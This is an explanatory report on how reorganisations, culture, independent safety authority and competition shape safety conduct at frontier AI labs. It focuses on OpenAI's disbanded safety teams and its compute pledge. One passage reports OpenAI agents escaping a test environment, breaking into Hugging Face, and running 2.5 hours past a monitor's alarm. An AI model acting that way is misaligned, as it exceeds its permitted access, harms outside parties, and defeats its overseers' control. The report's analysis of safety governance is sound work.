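# Organisational stability and culture at frontier AI labs: how reorganisations, mission statements and internal cohesion affect safety

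## The companies, their safety promises and the basic ideas

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have publicly promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to fund safety research, and to hold a model back if its safeguards are not ready. Over the same period they have reorganised teams, lost senior staff, changed their legal form and sold shares to outside investors. People who study AI governance disagree about whether these changes affect what the companies do about safety, or whether competition and money would have led to much the same conduct however the companies were organised. Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from nuclear power and spaceflight, where accidents led researchers to study organisations as well as machines.

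### Who owns the labs

Five companies matter most. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests.

- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a PBC under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26% in October 2025, with roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for current and former employees and other investors.
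- Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a PBC with shares on the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026. Its founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary shareholders' votes, and a body of financially disinterested trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, also has a hand in choosing the board, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).
- Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, sits inside Alphabet, a listed company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes through a special class of shares.
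- Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and builds its AI models in-house, is a listed company in which Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes.
- xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026 according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). Since July its official name has been SpaceXAI, as Moon noted in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

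Share ownership and control of the board are separate at these companies. The OpenAI Foundation holds about a quarter of the equity in OpenAI's business but appoints all its directors. According to SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), Musk can elect the whole board as long as he keeps a majority of the votes. Public investors have still put in large sums, including about $75 billion at SpaceX's listing in June (Ruwitch, *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*, 2026) and about $93.5 billion in Anthropic's completed offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Those investors mostly cannot vote out the management, but they can sell their shares, which matters to a company that needs to raise more money.

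### What a lab can promise

A safety commitment is a stated promise about safety that somebody could check in principle, which rules out statements like "We take safety seriously". Commitments come in several kinds, which differ a good deal in who can check them.

Promises about budgets are hard for outsiders to check, even when they include a number. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling very capable AI, spread over four years. Only someone with the company's internal allocation records can tell whether it is keeping such a promise, and a company could use very little of the computing power in the first year and still keep it. In practice, outsiders learn about budgets from former employees.

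Outsiders can tell whether a company has a safety team from job adverts, published papers and staff announcements. It is much harder for them to see the team's mandate, meaning what it can stop. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. A company can therefore break a promise to have a safety team publicly, by dissolving the team, or privately, by keeping the team and ignoring it.

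The most elaborate promises are in safety frameworks, published policies that link dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy, including all five labs. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines a "High" level of biological capability as the ability to give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests its models against this definition and withholds any that meet it until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk. A higher level, "Critical", also requires safeguards during development.

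A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing a model when the safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. xAI's framework had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development.

Outsiders can partly check whether a lab keeps its safety promises. Labs usually publish a safety report with a major model, and its date and contents show whether the company ran the promised tests before launch. But when a promise uses words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently", the company decides whether it has met it. A company can also escape a promise without breaking it by rewriting its framework before it has a model that the promise would constrain. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier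 pledges to pause unilaterally.

Journalists catch broken promises about disclosure more often than any other kind. If a company says it will publish test results with every major model and then releases one without them, anyone can see that it broke its promise. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's disclosures are complete, because they have no evidence of the incidents it keeps to itself.

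Some safety promises have become legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Each company still chooses most of the content and may change it if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI constrains the content more. Companies that sign it must set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A regulator or a court decides whether a company has complied with these duties, and either can demand documents that a journalist cannot.

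Safety behaviour is a better outcome to explain than the number of promises a company keeps or breaks. It means what a company observably does, such as the tests it runs, the launches it delays, the resources it spends and the incidents it discloses. Counting promises favours companies that promised little. xAI, for example, cannot break a pledge to halt development because it never made one. Existing scorecards mix promises with behaviour. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The panel looked at tests that companies had carried out when it graded risk assessment, but it mostly graded documents for safety frameworks. The overall grades are therefore a reasonable rough ranking but a poor measure of behaviour alone.

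### Safety culture

Rules and thresholds can't cover every situation. Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how people in an organisation treat risk when no rule settles the matter. For example, if an engineer sees an odd test result the night before a launch and no policy covers it, what happens next depends on what people in that company normally do.

The term "safety culture" came into wide use after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. Operators there had disabled safety systems to complete an overdue test. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used the term that year in its report on the accident, and in 1991 defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes that gives safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. In 1992 the group revised its account of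 Chernobyl, putting more weight on the reactor's flawed design and finding poor safety culture among the Soviet designers and regulators as well as the operators.

Later definitions are less absolute. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter of a report on American aviation, defines safety culture as the priority an organisation gives to safety relative to its other goals, and notes that an airline can be 100% safe only by not flying. The chapter relies on the management scholar Edgar Schein, who divided culture into three levels. Artefacts are the surface level, and include office layout, styles of communication and who gets promoted. Espoused values are the middle level, and include mission statements and written policies. Shared assumptions are the deepest level, and people take them so much for granted that they struggle to put them into words. Artefacts are the easiest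 to change and assumptions the hardest. If Schein is right, a company can rewrite its mission statement without much effect on how its engineers treat a bad test result, and shared assumptions can change while the statement stays the same.

The IAEA now lists ten traits of a good safety culture. Several would fit any well-run office. The more informative ones for an AI lab are that staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation, that leaders support cautious decisions, and that people treat minor anomalies as possible warnings. These traits are hard to measure, even from inside an organisation. When the safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed its employees in 2023, 37% replied. The National Academies also caution that surveys capture only the surface of a culture at one moment.

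### Two theories of accidents

How much can a good organisation achieve? Two schools of research give different answers, and the difference carries over to AI.

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the pessimistic answer in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, and the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water. Each fault was small, but Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow each other too fast for anyone to intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly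 coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, so neither is prone to this type of accident. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity.

Perrow also thought that better management could not fix the problem. Tightly coupled systems need central control and strict drill, while complex systems need people on site who are free to improvise, and he did not believe that one organisation could provide both.

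Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts, studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station because they seemed to do dangerous work with few serious accidents. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations. A carrier is strictly hierarchical, yet the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. In one well-known case, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on shore until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman received a formal commendation. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised such findings as five habits: paying attention to small failures, distrusting simple explanations, watching front-line work closely, preparing to recover from errors, and letting the person who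 knows most make the decision.

The obvious weakness of this research is its selection of organisations that were already doing well. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against near-accidents with American nuclear weapons and found that the evidence fitted Perrow's better. The research may also not apply to AI labs, because a carrier crew lands aircraft thousands of times and learns from the repetition, whereas a lab releases a different model every few months.

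Still, the two schools agree that looking at components one by one is not enough. Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that AI developers make this mistake when they treat a model's benchmark scores as evidence of safety, since many accidents happen while every part works as intended. They find the preconditions of disaster widespread in the technology industry, including constant rush, cultures of "no bad news" and risk management done for its own sake. They also reject talk of catastrophe from hypothetical future AI, the main subject of the labs' frameworks, so they only partly support applying these lessons to frontier labs.

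### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Neither theory explains well how a careful organisation becomes careless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its booster rockets, and one seal failed in the cold that morning. Kroll and colleagues recall how the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated the effect of cold on the rubber at a televised hearing. It was harder to explain why NASA had launched, because engineers had known about trouble with the O-rings for years.

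The boosters were designed so that hot gas would never reach the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas reached one of the rings and eroded it. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, investigated, ran tests and concluded that the ring had enough margin to tolerate some erosion. The shuttle flew again and came back. More damage appeared on later flights, and each time the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted. By 1985 most flights showed some damage, and the engineers documented it as an expected result even though it violated the original design.

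On the eve of the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier launch. NASA managers correctly objected that the data were inconclusive, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The contractor normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. Pressure to ship or meet a schedule is called production pressure when it shifts the burden of proof onto those urging caution, as it did here.

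Vaughan called the longer process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to see departures from safety norms as normal because nothing has gone wrong. Her most surprising finding was that almost everyone had followed procedure at every step and believed the risk was acceptable. Earlier accounts had blamed managers for knowingly risking lives.

The idea of deviance becoming normal is easy to overuse. Companies sometimes loosen a safety rule because good evidence shows that it was too strict, and from outside this can look exactly the same. The difference is the evidence for the change. If a test could have revealed the danger and did not, that is a reason to relax the rule. A run of launches without disaster is a much weaker reason, particularly when the disaster would be rare.

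### Stability, clarity and cohesion

When people call a lab unstable or say its culture has changed, they can mean at least three things. Stability concerns who is in charge and which teams exist. Mission clarity is whether staff know which goal takes priority when goals conflict. Cohesion is how far staff agree with one another and whether they stay.

A company can be stable at one level and unstable at another. In 2026 xAI got a new owner and a new name within about five months, while Musk remained in control. Reliable work also does not always depend on a settled staff. The aircraft carriers that the Berkeley group admired rotated their crews constantly, and maintained their standards through relentless training and a very clear idea of what mattered on deck.

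Mission clarity takes more than a mission statement. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic (2026) describes its own as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". An engineer who wants to know whether to delay a launch by two weeks will not find the answer in either statement, but is more likely to find it in how her managers handled the last request for a delay.

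Cohesion is the hardest of the three to judge, because agreement can mean that everyone cares about safety or that nobody dares to object. Cohesion can also rise as stability falls. If the people who dislike a company's direction resign together, the company loses experienced staff and perhaps whole teams, but those who remain probably agree with each other more.

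## Four views of what makes a lab keep its safety promises

People who agree that a lab is unstable can still disagree about whether that matters for safety, usually because they disagree about why a company would keep a safety promise once doing so hurts its business. Suppose a lab has promised to hold back any model that fails a certain test. A model fails it, and a rival has just launched something better. Some people think the lab's habits will decide whether it keeps the promise. Others think it depends on who has the power to stop a launch, on how closely safety staff work with researchers, or on the rival.

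### Culture decides

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned after three and a half years at the company and published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He had helped draft the company's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Other safety staff had left with similar complaints, including Jan Leike, whose resignation Goldman and Kahn covered in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Robinson's diagnosis was a little different. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 noted in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that he placed the problem in the company's culture, at a deeper level than particular rules or new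 laws.

Robinson's argument starts from "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing a system, watching for problems, and strengthening the safeguards when it finds them. He objected that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as Bot Mutiny reported in *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He also objected that the failures grow in scale as systems become more capable.

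Under iterative deployment, the company learns from failures which safeguards it needs. That works tolerably well while a failure means a chatbot giving bad advice that engineers can correct within days, but badly once a single failure can do irreversible damage. Such a failure can happen even if no one is reckless. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices".

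His example was an incident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a long Chinese-language account of the essay, says that OpenAI then tightened its security, but its defences soon failed again. The monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone ended the training run by hand. The same account says OpenAI was not alone in having such trouble, since Anthropic had once switched off its own safeguards through a configuration error.

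Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft flying safely or running a reactor without a meltdown. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he concluded. He wanted labs to copy nuclear plants' layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. He also wanted them to work out how to make models behave safely when nobody is watching, and to do so before building much stronger ones.

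The main premise of the culture view is that written rules leave the hard decisions open, such as whether a safeguard is sufficient. On this view, people who are always rushing to the next launch will tend to decide in favour of launching, and a better-worded framework won't change that.

OpenAI disputes the charge. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. In a fuller reply to Bloomberg, which Constantin summarises, the company said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

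This reply has some merit. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests, which a company that always put the schedule first would not have done. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and shelving a launch does not address dangers that arise before launch. Most of the improvements OpenAI listed are also repairs made after a failure, the approach Robinson criticised.

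Kroll and colleagues share much of Robinson's diagnosis, including the complaint about constant rush, but their account of safety casts doubt on culture as the cure. They think safety emerges from people, incentives, machines and management acting on each other, and they criticise "solutionist" thinking, which assumes that a problem can be solved once rather than managed and repaired indefinitely. If they are right, a company cannot install a safety culture as if it were a mechanism. If OpenAI hired ten reactor operators but launch dates and promotions still rewarded speed, the newcomers' procedures would probably become mere paperwork.

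Kroll and colleagues also argue that incentives drive culture, which would make OpenAI's culture partly a result of what the company rewards. But they think some practices help, including senior posts dedicated to safety, honest self-criticism after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. A manager can set up all of these, but none guarantees that anyone will listen to the people who point out problems.

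The comparison with older industries is also imperfect. Aviation became careful partly through trial and error, and Kroll and colleagues recall the saying that its checklists "are written in blood". AI companies may be able to learn from those accidents without repeating them. But engineers have spent decades cataloguing how reactors and airliners fail, and nobody has a comparable catalogue for AI agents.

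Josh Marshall, writing in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, thought Robinson more reliable than most insiders because he does not come from Silicon Valley and joined OpenAI in 2023 doubting both the enthusiasts and the people predicting catastrophe. Marshall also suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of the company's assumptions during his three years there. Robinson's job was to explain models and their risks to outsiders, so he was better placed to see how the company handled launches than how researchers made decisions months earlier.

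### Independent authority decides

Careful people can still drift into danger if nobody has the standing to stop them. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Diane Vaughan's idea to frontier labs. They describe four mechanisms that make departures from safety norms seem normal:

- Production pressure, familiar from the Challenger launch, makes safety work look like friction.
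- False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. When a model passes its tests and nothing terrible follows its release, staff count this in favour of both the model and the tests.
- Structural secrecy is the tendency of an ordinary division of labour to keep safety information away from the people who could act on it. Nobody has to hide anything.
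- Erosion of independent oversight happens as regulators and the companies they regulate grow used to working together. AI labs mostly define, run and enforce their own tests, so they start with little independent oversight to erode.

Barkett and colleagues use three disasters as evidence, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Challenger illustrates production pressure and false assurance. For Three Mile Island, they focus on the years before the valve stuck, when operators got into the habit of handling small anomalies with informal workarounds and not reporting them. By 1979, actual practice differed greatly from the written procedures.

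Their third case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Under pressure from a new Airbus, Boeing modified its old 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. The company later gave the software more authority while leaving it dependent on a single sensor, and someone judged each change acceptable. Faulty sensor readings led to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was supposed to check the design, had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees acting as its representatives. When the FAA's own engineers raised concerns about the process, their managers overruled them.

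In all three cases, according to Barkett and colleagues, people raised concerns and their superiors overruled them, all through the proper channels. They argue that more rules would therefore not help much, since the drift happens while everyone is following the rules. They propose taking safety staff out of the chain of command responsible for launches and giving them the power to delay or halt a launch, which managers under pressure to ship could not override. Anyone with a safety objection would get a written answer and could appeal around those managers. A release would move to its next stage only on positive evidence that it was safe, the reverse of what happened on the eve of the Challenger launch.

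They also want outside checks modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of the FAA and publishes its findings in full. They would add an anonymous, no-fault incident-reporting system like the one pilots use.

OpenAI has a similar structure on paper. According to 新智元, the Safety and Security Committee of its Foundation's board has final approval over safety decisions. Below the board, however, the company's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the kind of arrangement that Barkett and colleagues would abolish.

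Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove drift is under way at AI labs, because complete evidence of it exists only after a disaster. The resignations and rewritten policies they cite, they note, would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They concede that AI developers are far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, and that an AI model's failures are harder to inspect than an eroded O-ring. They say their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

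That last concession matters more than they acknowledge, because all three cases are disasters. To learn whether independent safety staff make the difference, one would have to find companies that faced the same pressures without an accident and check who could stop a launch there. The Berkeley researchers had the opposite problem because they studied only organisations that were doing well. Barkett and colleagues do cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But if the dynamics occur in every industry, finding them at a lab does little to show whether that lab is heading for an accident.

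The 737 MAX also raises a problem for the remedy. The FAA was legally independent of Boeing and could refuse to certify the aircraft, but it failed because it had come to rely on Boeing's staff and analysis. An independent body needs its own experts to disagree with the company, and Barkett and colleagues themselves point out that people learn to evaluate frontier models by building them.

### Safety staff work better inside research

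The managers' case can start from the shortage of outside expertise. OpenAI executives, including Greg Brockman and Mark Chen, have defended placing safety staff inside the research organisation. They argue that a separate team sees models late, and that the rest of the company files away its warnings instead of acting on them. The argument is a serious one, although critics see it as an excuse for closing safety teams and may be right in some cases.

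Researchers make many of the choices that shape a model early in its development, including what data it learns from, which behaviour training rewards, and what tools and permissions it gets. A separate safety team that receives a nearly finished model can test it, write a report, ask for a filter, or object. By then the company has spent most of the money, and fixing a deep fault may mean training the model again, so an objection a week before launch is very expensive to accept. A researcher on the training team who notices the same fault three months earlier can change the training.

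Some of the best support for this view comes from people who favour other remedies. Kroll and colleagues argue that removing a hazard from a design is better than controlling it afterwards, and complain that AI developers neglect this. Barkett and colleagues warn that a lab may document the findings of its red teams, the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses, without letting those findings change the outcome. The managers make nearly the same complaint, and separating the safety team from the rest of the lab could make the problem worse by adding another boundary for information to cross. Robinson's experience also supports this view. He oversaw 12 safety reports, each for a model about to launch, and felt that the company was too busy sprinting to consider big changes.

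The difficulty comes when safety and the schedule conflict. A safety researcher inside a product or training team usually reports to a manager whose project would be delayed if the researcher objected. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's safety engineers likewise reported to managers who were under pressure to launch. Boeing is a more troubling precedent, because its representatives worked inside the company, could see the aircraft being developed and had formal authority from the regulator, yet the arrangement still failed. A defender of integration could answer that Boeing's representatives were there to certify a design, whereas safety staff at a lab are supposed to shape one. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain who will say no if the safety staff fail to influence the design.

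Integration is also hard to verify. Outsiders notice when a separate safety team disappears, but if a company spreads thirty safety researchers across its research groups, they can't easily tell six months later whether those researchers still work on safety. After a year or so, outsiders should be able to distinguish real integration from a quiet closure. If the integration is real, the company should be testing models earlier in training and changing them in response, and its researchers should still be publishing on safety.

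A lab could do both by putting most safety staff inside research and keeping a small separate body with the power to stop a launch. Many people on either side could probably accept that, but they would still argue about whether the chief executive could overrule the separate body.

### Competition decides

The discussion so far assumes that managers have a real choice, but some people think competition leaves them little. They argue that a lab that delays a model loses customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't, so whoever runs the lab makes much the same decisions. Barkett and colleagues describe the pressure as commercial competition among a handful of labs, combined with rivalry between the United States and China, and they see few precedents for it outside wartime.

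Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put the idea into a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity, *e*, is how much each team minds a rival's success. At *e* = 0 a team is equally happy whoever wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

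In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore overtakes whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so *d*/*e* is the highest safety the leader can choose and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is at most 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead halves, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

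That formula does not include boards, safety teams or mission statements. An organisation could perhaps affect *e*, since staff who care more about a good outcome than about who achieves it have less reason to undercut a careful rival. Otherwise, making the race safer requires changing its rules for everyone.

Some lab leaders have reached a similar conclusion. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for safety standards enforced from outside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the whole industry to slow down, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the plan. A lab that slows down alone falls behind, which a rule binding every lab would largely prevent. Robinson blames culture for the failures, but he also thinks that government regulation is necessary, according to Talking Points Memo, and that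 the push for safety has to come from outside the company, according to 新智元.

Labs in the same race behave differently, which is an obvious objection to the view that rivals and investors explain nearly everything. The Future of Life Institute, for example, graded Anthropic far above xAI. A defender could reply that labs have different leads and customers, which allow them different amounts of safety. That may be true, but it makes the view harder to test, because almost any difference between two labs could then count as a difference in competitive position.

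The model's assumptions are also pessimistic. There may be no single winner, and some safety work makes a product more reliable and so easier to sell. Outside rules also have weaknesses. Barkett and colleagues warn that the companies with the most to gain from lax standards also have the most influence over how governments write them. A lab leader who asks for enforcement also gives up nothing until an enforceable rule exists.

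### What each view predicts

Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, so it is more useful to ask where the views lead to different expectations about what a lab will do. Barkett and colleagues suggest one test. If labs are learning, changes to their safety frameworks should follow new safety information and should refine or strengthen the thresholds. If labs are drifting, changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and the language should become more permissive. But someone who thinks competition decides whether labs keep their promises would also expect the second pattern. Separating the drift and competition views would require seeing whether labs with a strong independent check loosen their frameworks less than others do.

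A rival's launch is probably the most informative event, because it puts pressure on every lab at about the same time. A founder's departure is probably the least informative, since founders often leave when much else is changing. The expectations below follow from each view's main premise and concern a lab's actions rather than its statements.

| View | The lab dissolves a safety team | A founder leaves | The lab lists its shares | A rival launches a stronger model |
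| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culture decides | Little changes if good habits survive; if habits were poor, safety had already slipped | Slow change, depending on whom the successors promote | Little change at first, then decline if the lab starts to reward growth over care | Labs differ: those with careful habits finish their tests |
| Independent authority decides | Launches get faster if the team could stop them; little changes if it could only advise | Little change while the independent body keeps its powers | Safeguards weaken unless someone outside management can still refuse a launch | Labs differ: those where managers can override safety staff cut tests |
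| Safety staff work better inside research | Safety work continues and starts earlier, if the staff move into research and stay | Little change unless the founder led the safety work within research | Little change, because safety is part of building the model | Few cuts, because staff did most of the safety work before the final weeks |
| Competition decides | No change beyond a trend that rivals share | No lasting change, because the successor faces the same pressure | Costly promises weaken as investors press for growth | Most labs hurry or loosen their promises, whatever their structure |

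## Whether breaking up safety teams weakens safety work: OpenAI from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI closed three teams concerned with safety between May 2024 and February 2026, and in July 2026 it put its remaining safety staff under a research executive. The three teams had different jobs: Superalignment did long-term research, AGI Readiness advised the company's leaders, and Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission. There is therefore no reason to expect their closures to have had the same effect. Preparedness, which assesses new models for catastrophic risks, matters more to launches than those three did, and OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether the company closed it too.

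### Superalignment

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems follow people's intentions). OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. Existing training methods relied on people judging a model's output, which they cannot do reliably when the model is far more capable than they are. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human. The team would test its methods by deliberately training misbehaving models and checking that it could catch them, then use vast computing power to scale up the automated research.

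The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in the same week of May 2024. Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that OpenAI then told the remaining staff it was disbanding the team of about 25 and reassigning them within the company. Leike left in protest, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Sutskever, by contrast, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was both safe and beneficial, according to Goldman and Kahn.

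OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw some merit in no longer isolating them, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described an approach with much more testing of models in development and less theory about future ones. This changed the research programme as well as the team structure. A researcher who moves from studying superhuman AI to testing the next model still works on safety, but no longer on the problem that Superalignment was supposed to solve.

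Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April 2024, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term dangers of very capable AI remained. He thought those who left had each given up independently. Some of those who stayed, he said, had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, so the closure did not end the research completely.

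### The pledge of 20% of computing power

OpenAI had announced this team with a pledge of a specific share of its computing power, which makes the pledge a good test of what happens to a promise when the team it is tied to is broken up. The announcement worded the pledge in two ways. At the top, OpenAI said that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same 20% over four years to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It called the new team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

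Both versions of the pledge are based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount does not grow with the company. If OpenAI had ten times as much compute in 2026, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the total.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to its 20%. OpenAI reassessed its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Managers routinely refused Superalignment's flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, tried and failed to remove Altman. Another said it had been a problem from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for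 comment.

These sources were anonymous, and people who worked with a disbanded team may have been inclined to blame management. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* later put the team's share of compute at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

Even that figure does not quite prove a breach, because OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources listed several possibilities, including 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, and 1% to 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Under the last of these, a team that received 1% or 2% in its first year would have been on schedule.

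In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of US senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it was not doing so, what the real percentage was. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He also wrote that the commitment had always been to safety work across the company rather than to a single team.

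OpenAI is partly right, since it said in the announcement that other teams would contribute. But it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as additional. Kwon's letter referred to AI safety in general. Under that wording, OpenAI could count computing power used to build a better content filter for ChatGPT, which the original pledge did not cover.

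OpenAI failed to keep the pledge as a promise to the Superalignment team, but if the pledge covers the whole company, it runs until July 2027. Closing the team did not cause the shortfall, because managers were already refusing requests while the team existed. But the closure scattered the people best placed to notice whether OpenAI ever made up the difference.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

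OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team, in October 2024. The team worked on whether OpenAI and the world were ready to develop and govern artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely. Its leader, Miles Brundage, who said his audience was OpenAI's executives and board, resigned after six years at the company. His message to colleagues, reproduced in The Obsolete Newsletter, did not give the team's size. The economic researchers, who had until recently been part of the team, moved under OpenAI's new chief economist. OpenAI distributed the rest among other teams, and Brundage was arranging to transfer some projects to a new group called Mission Alignment.

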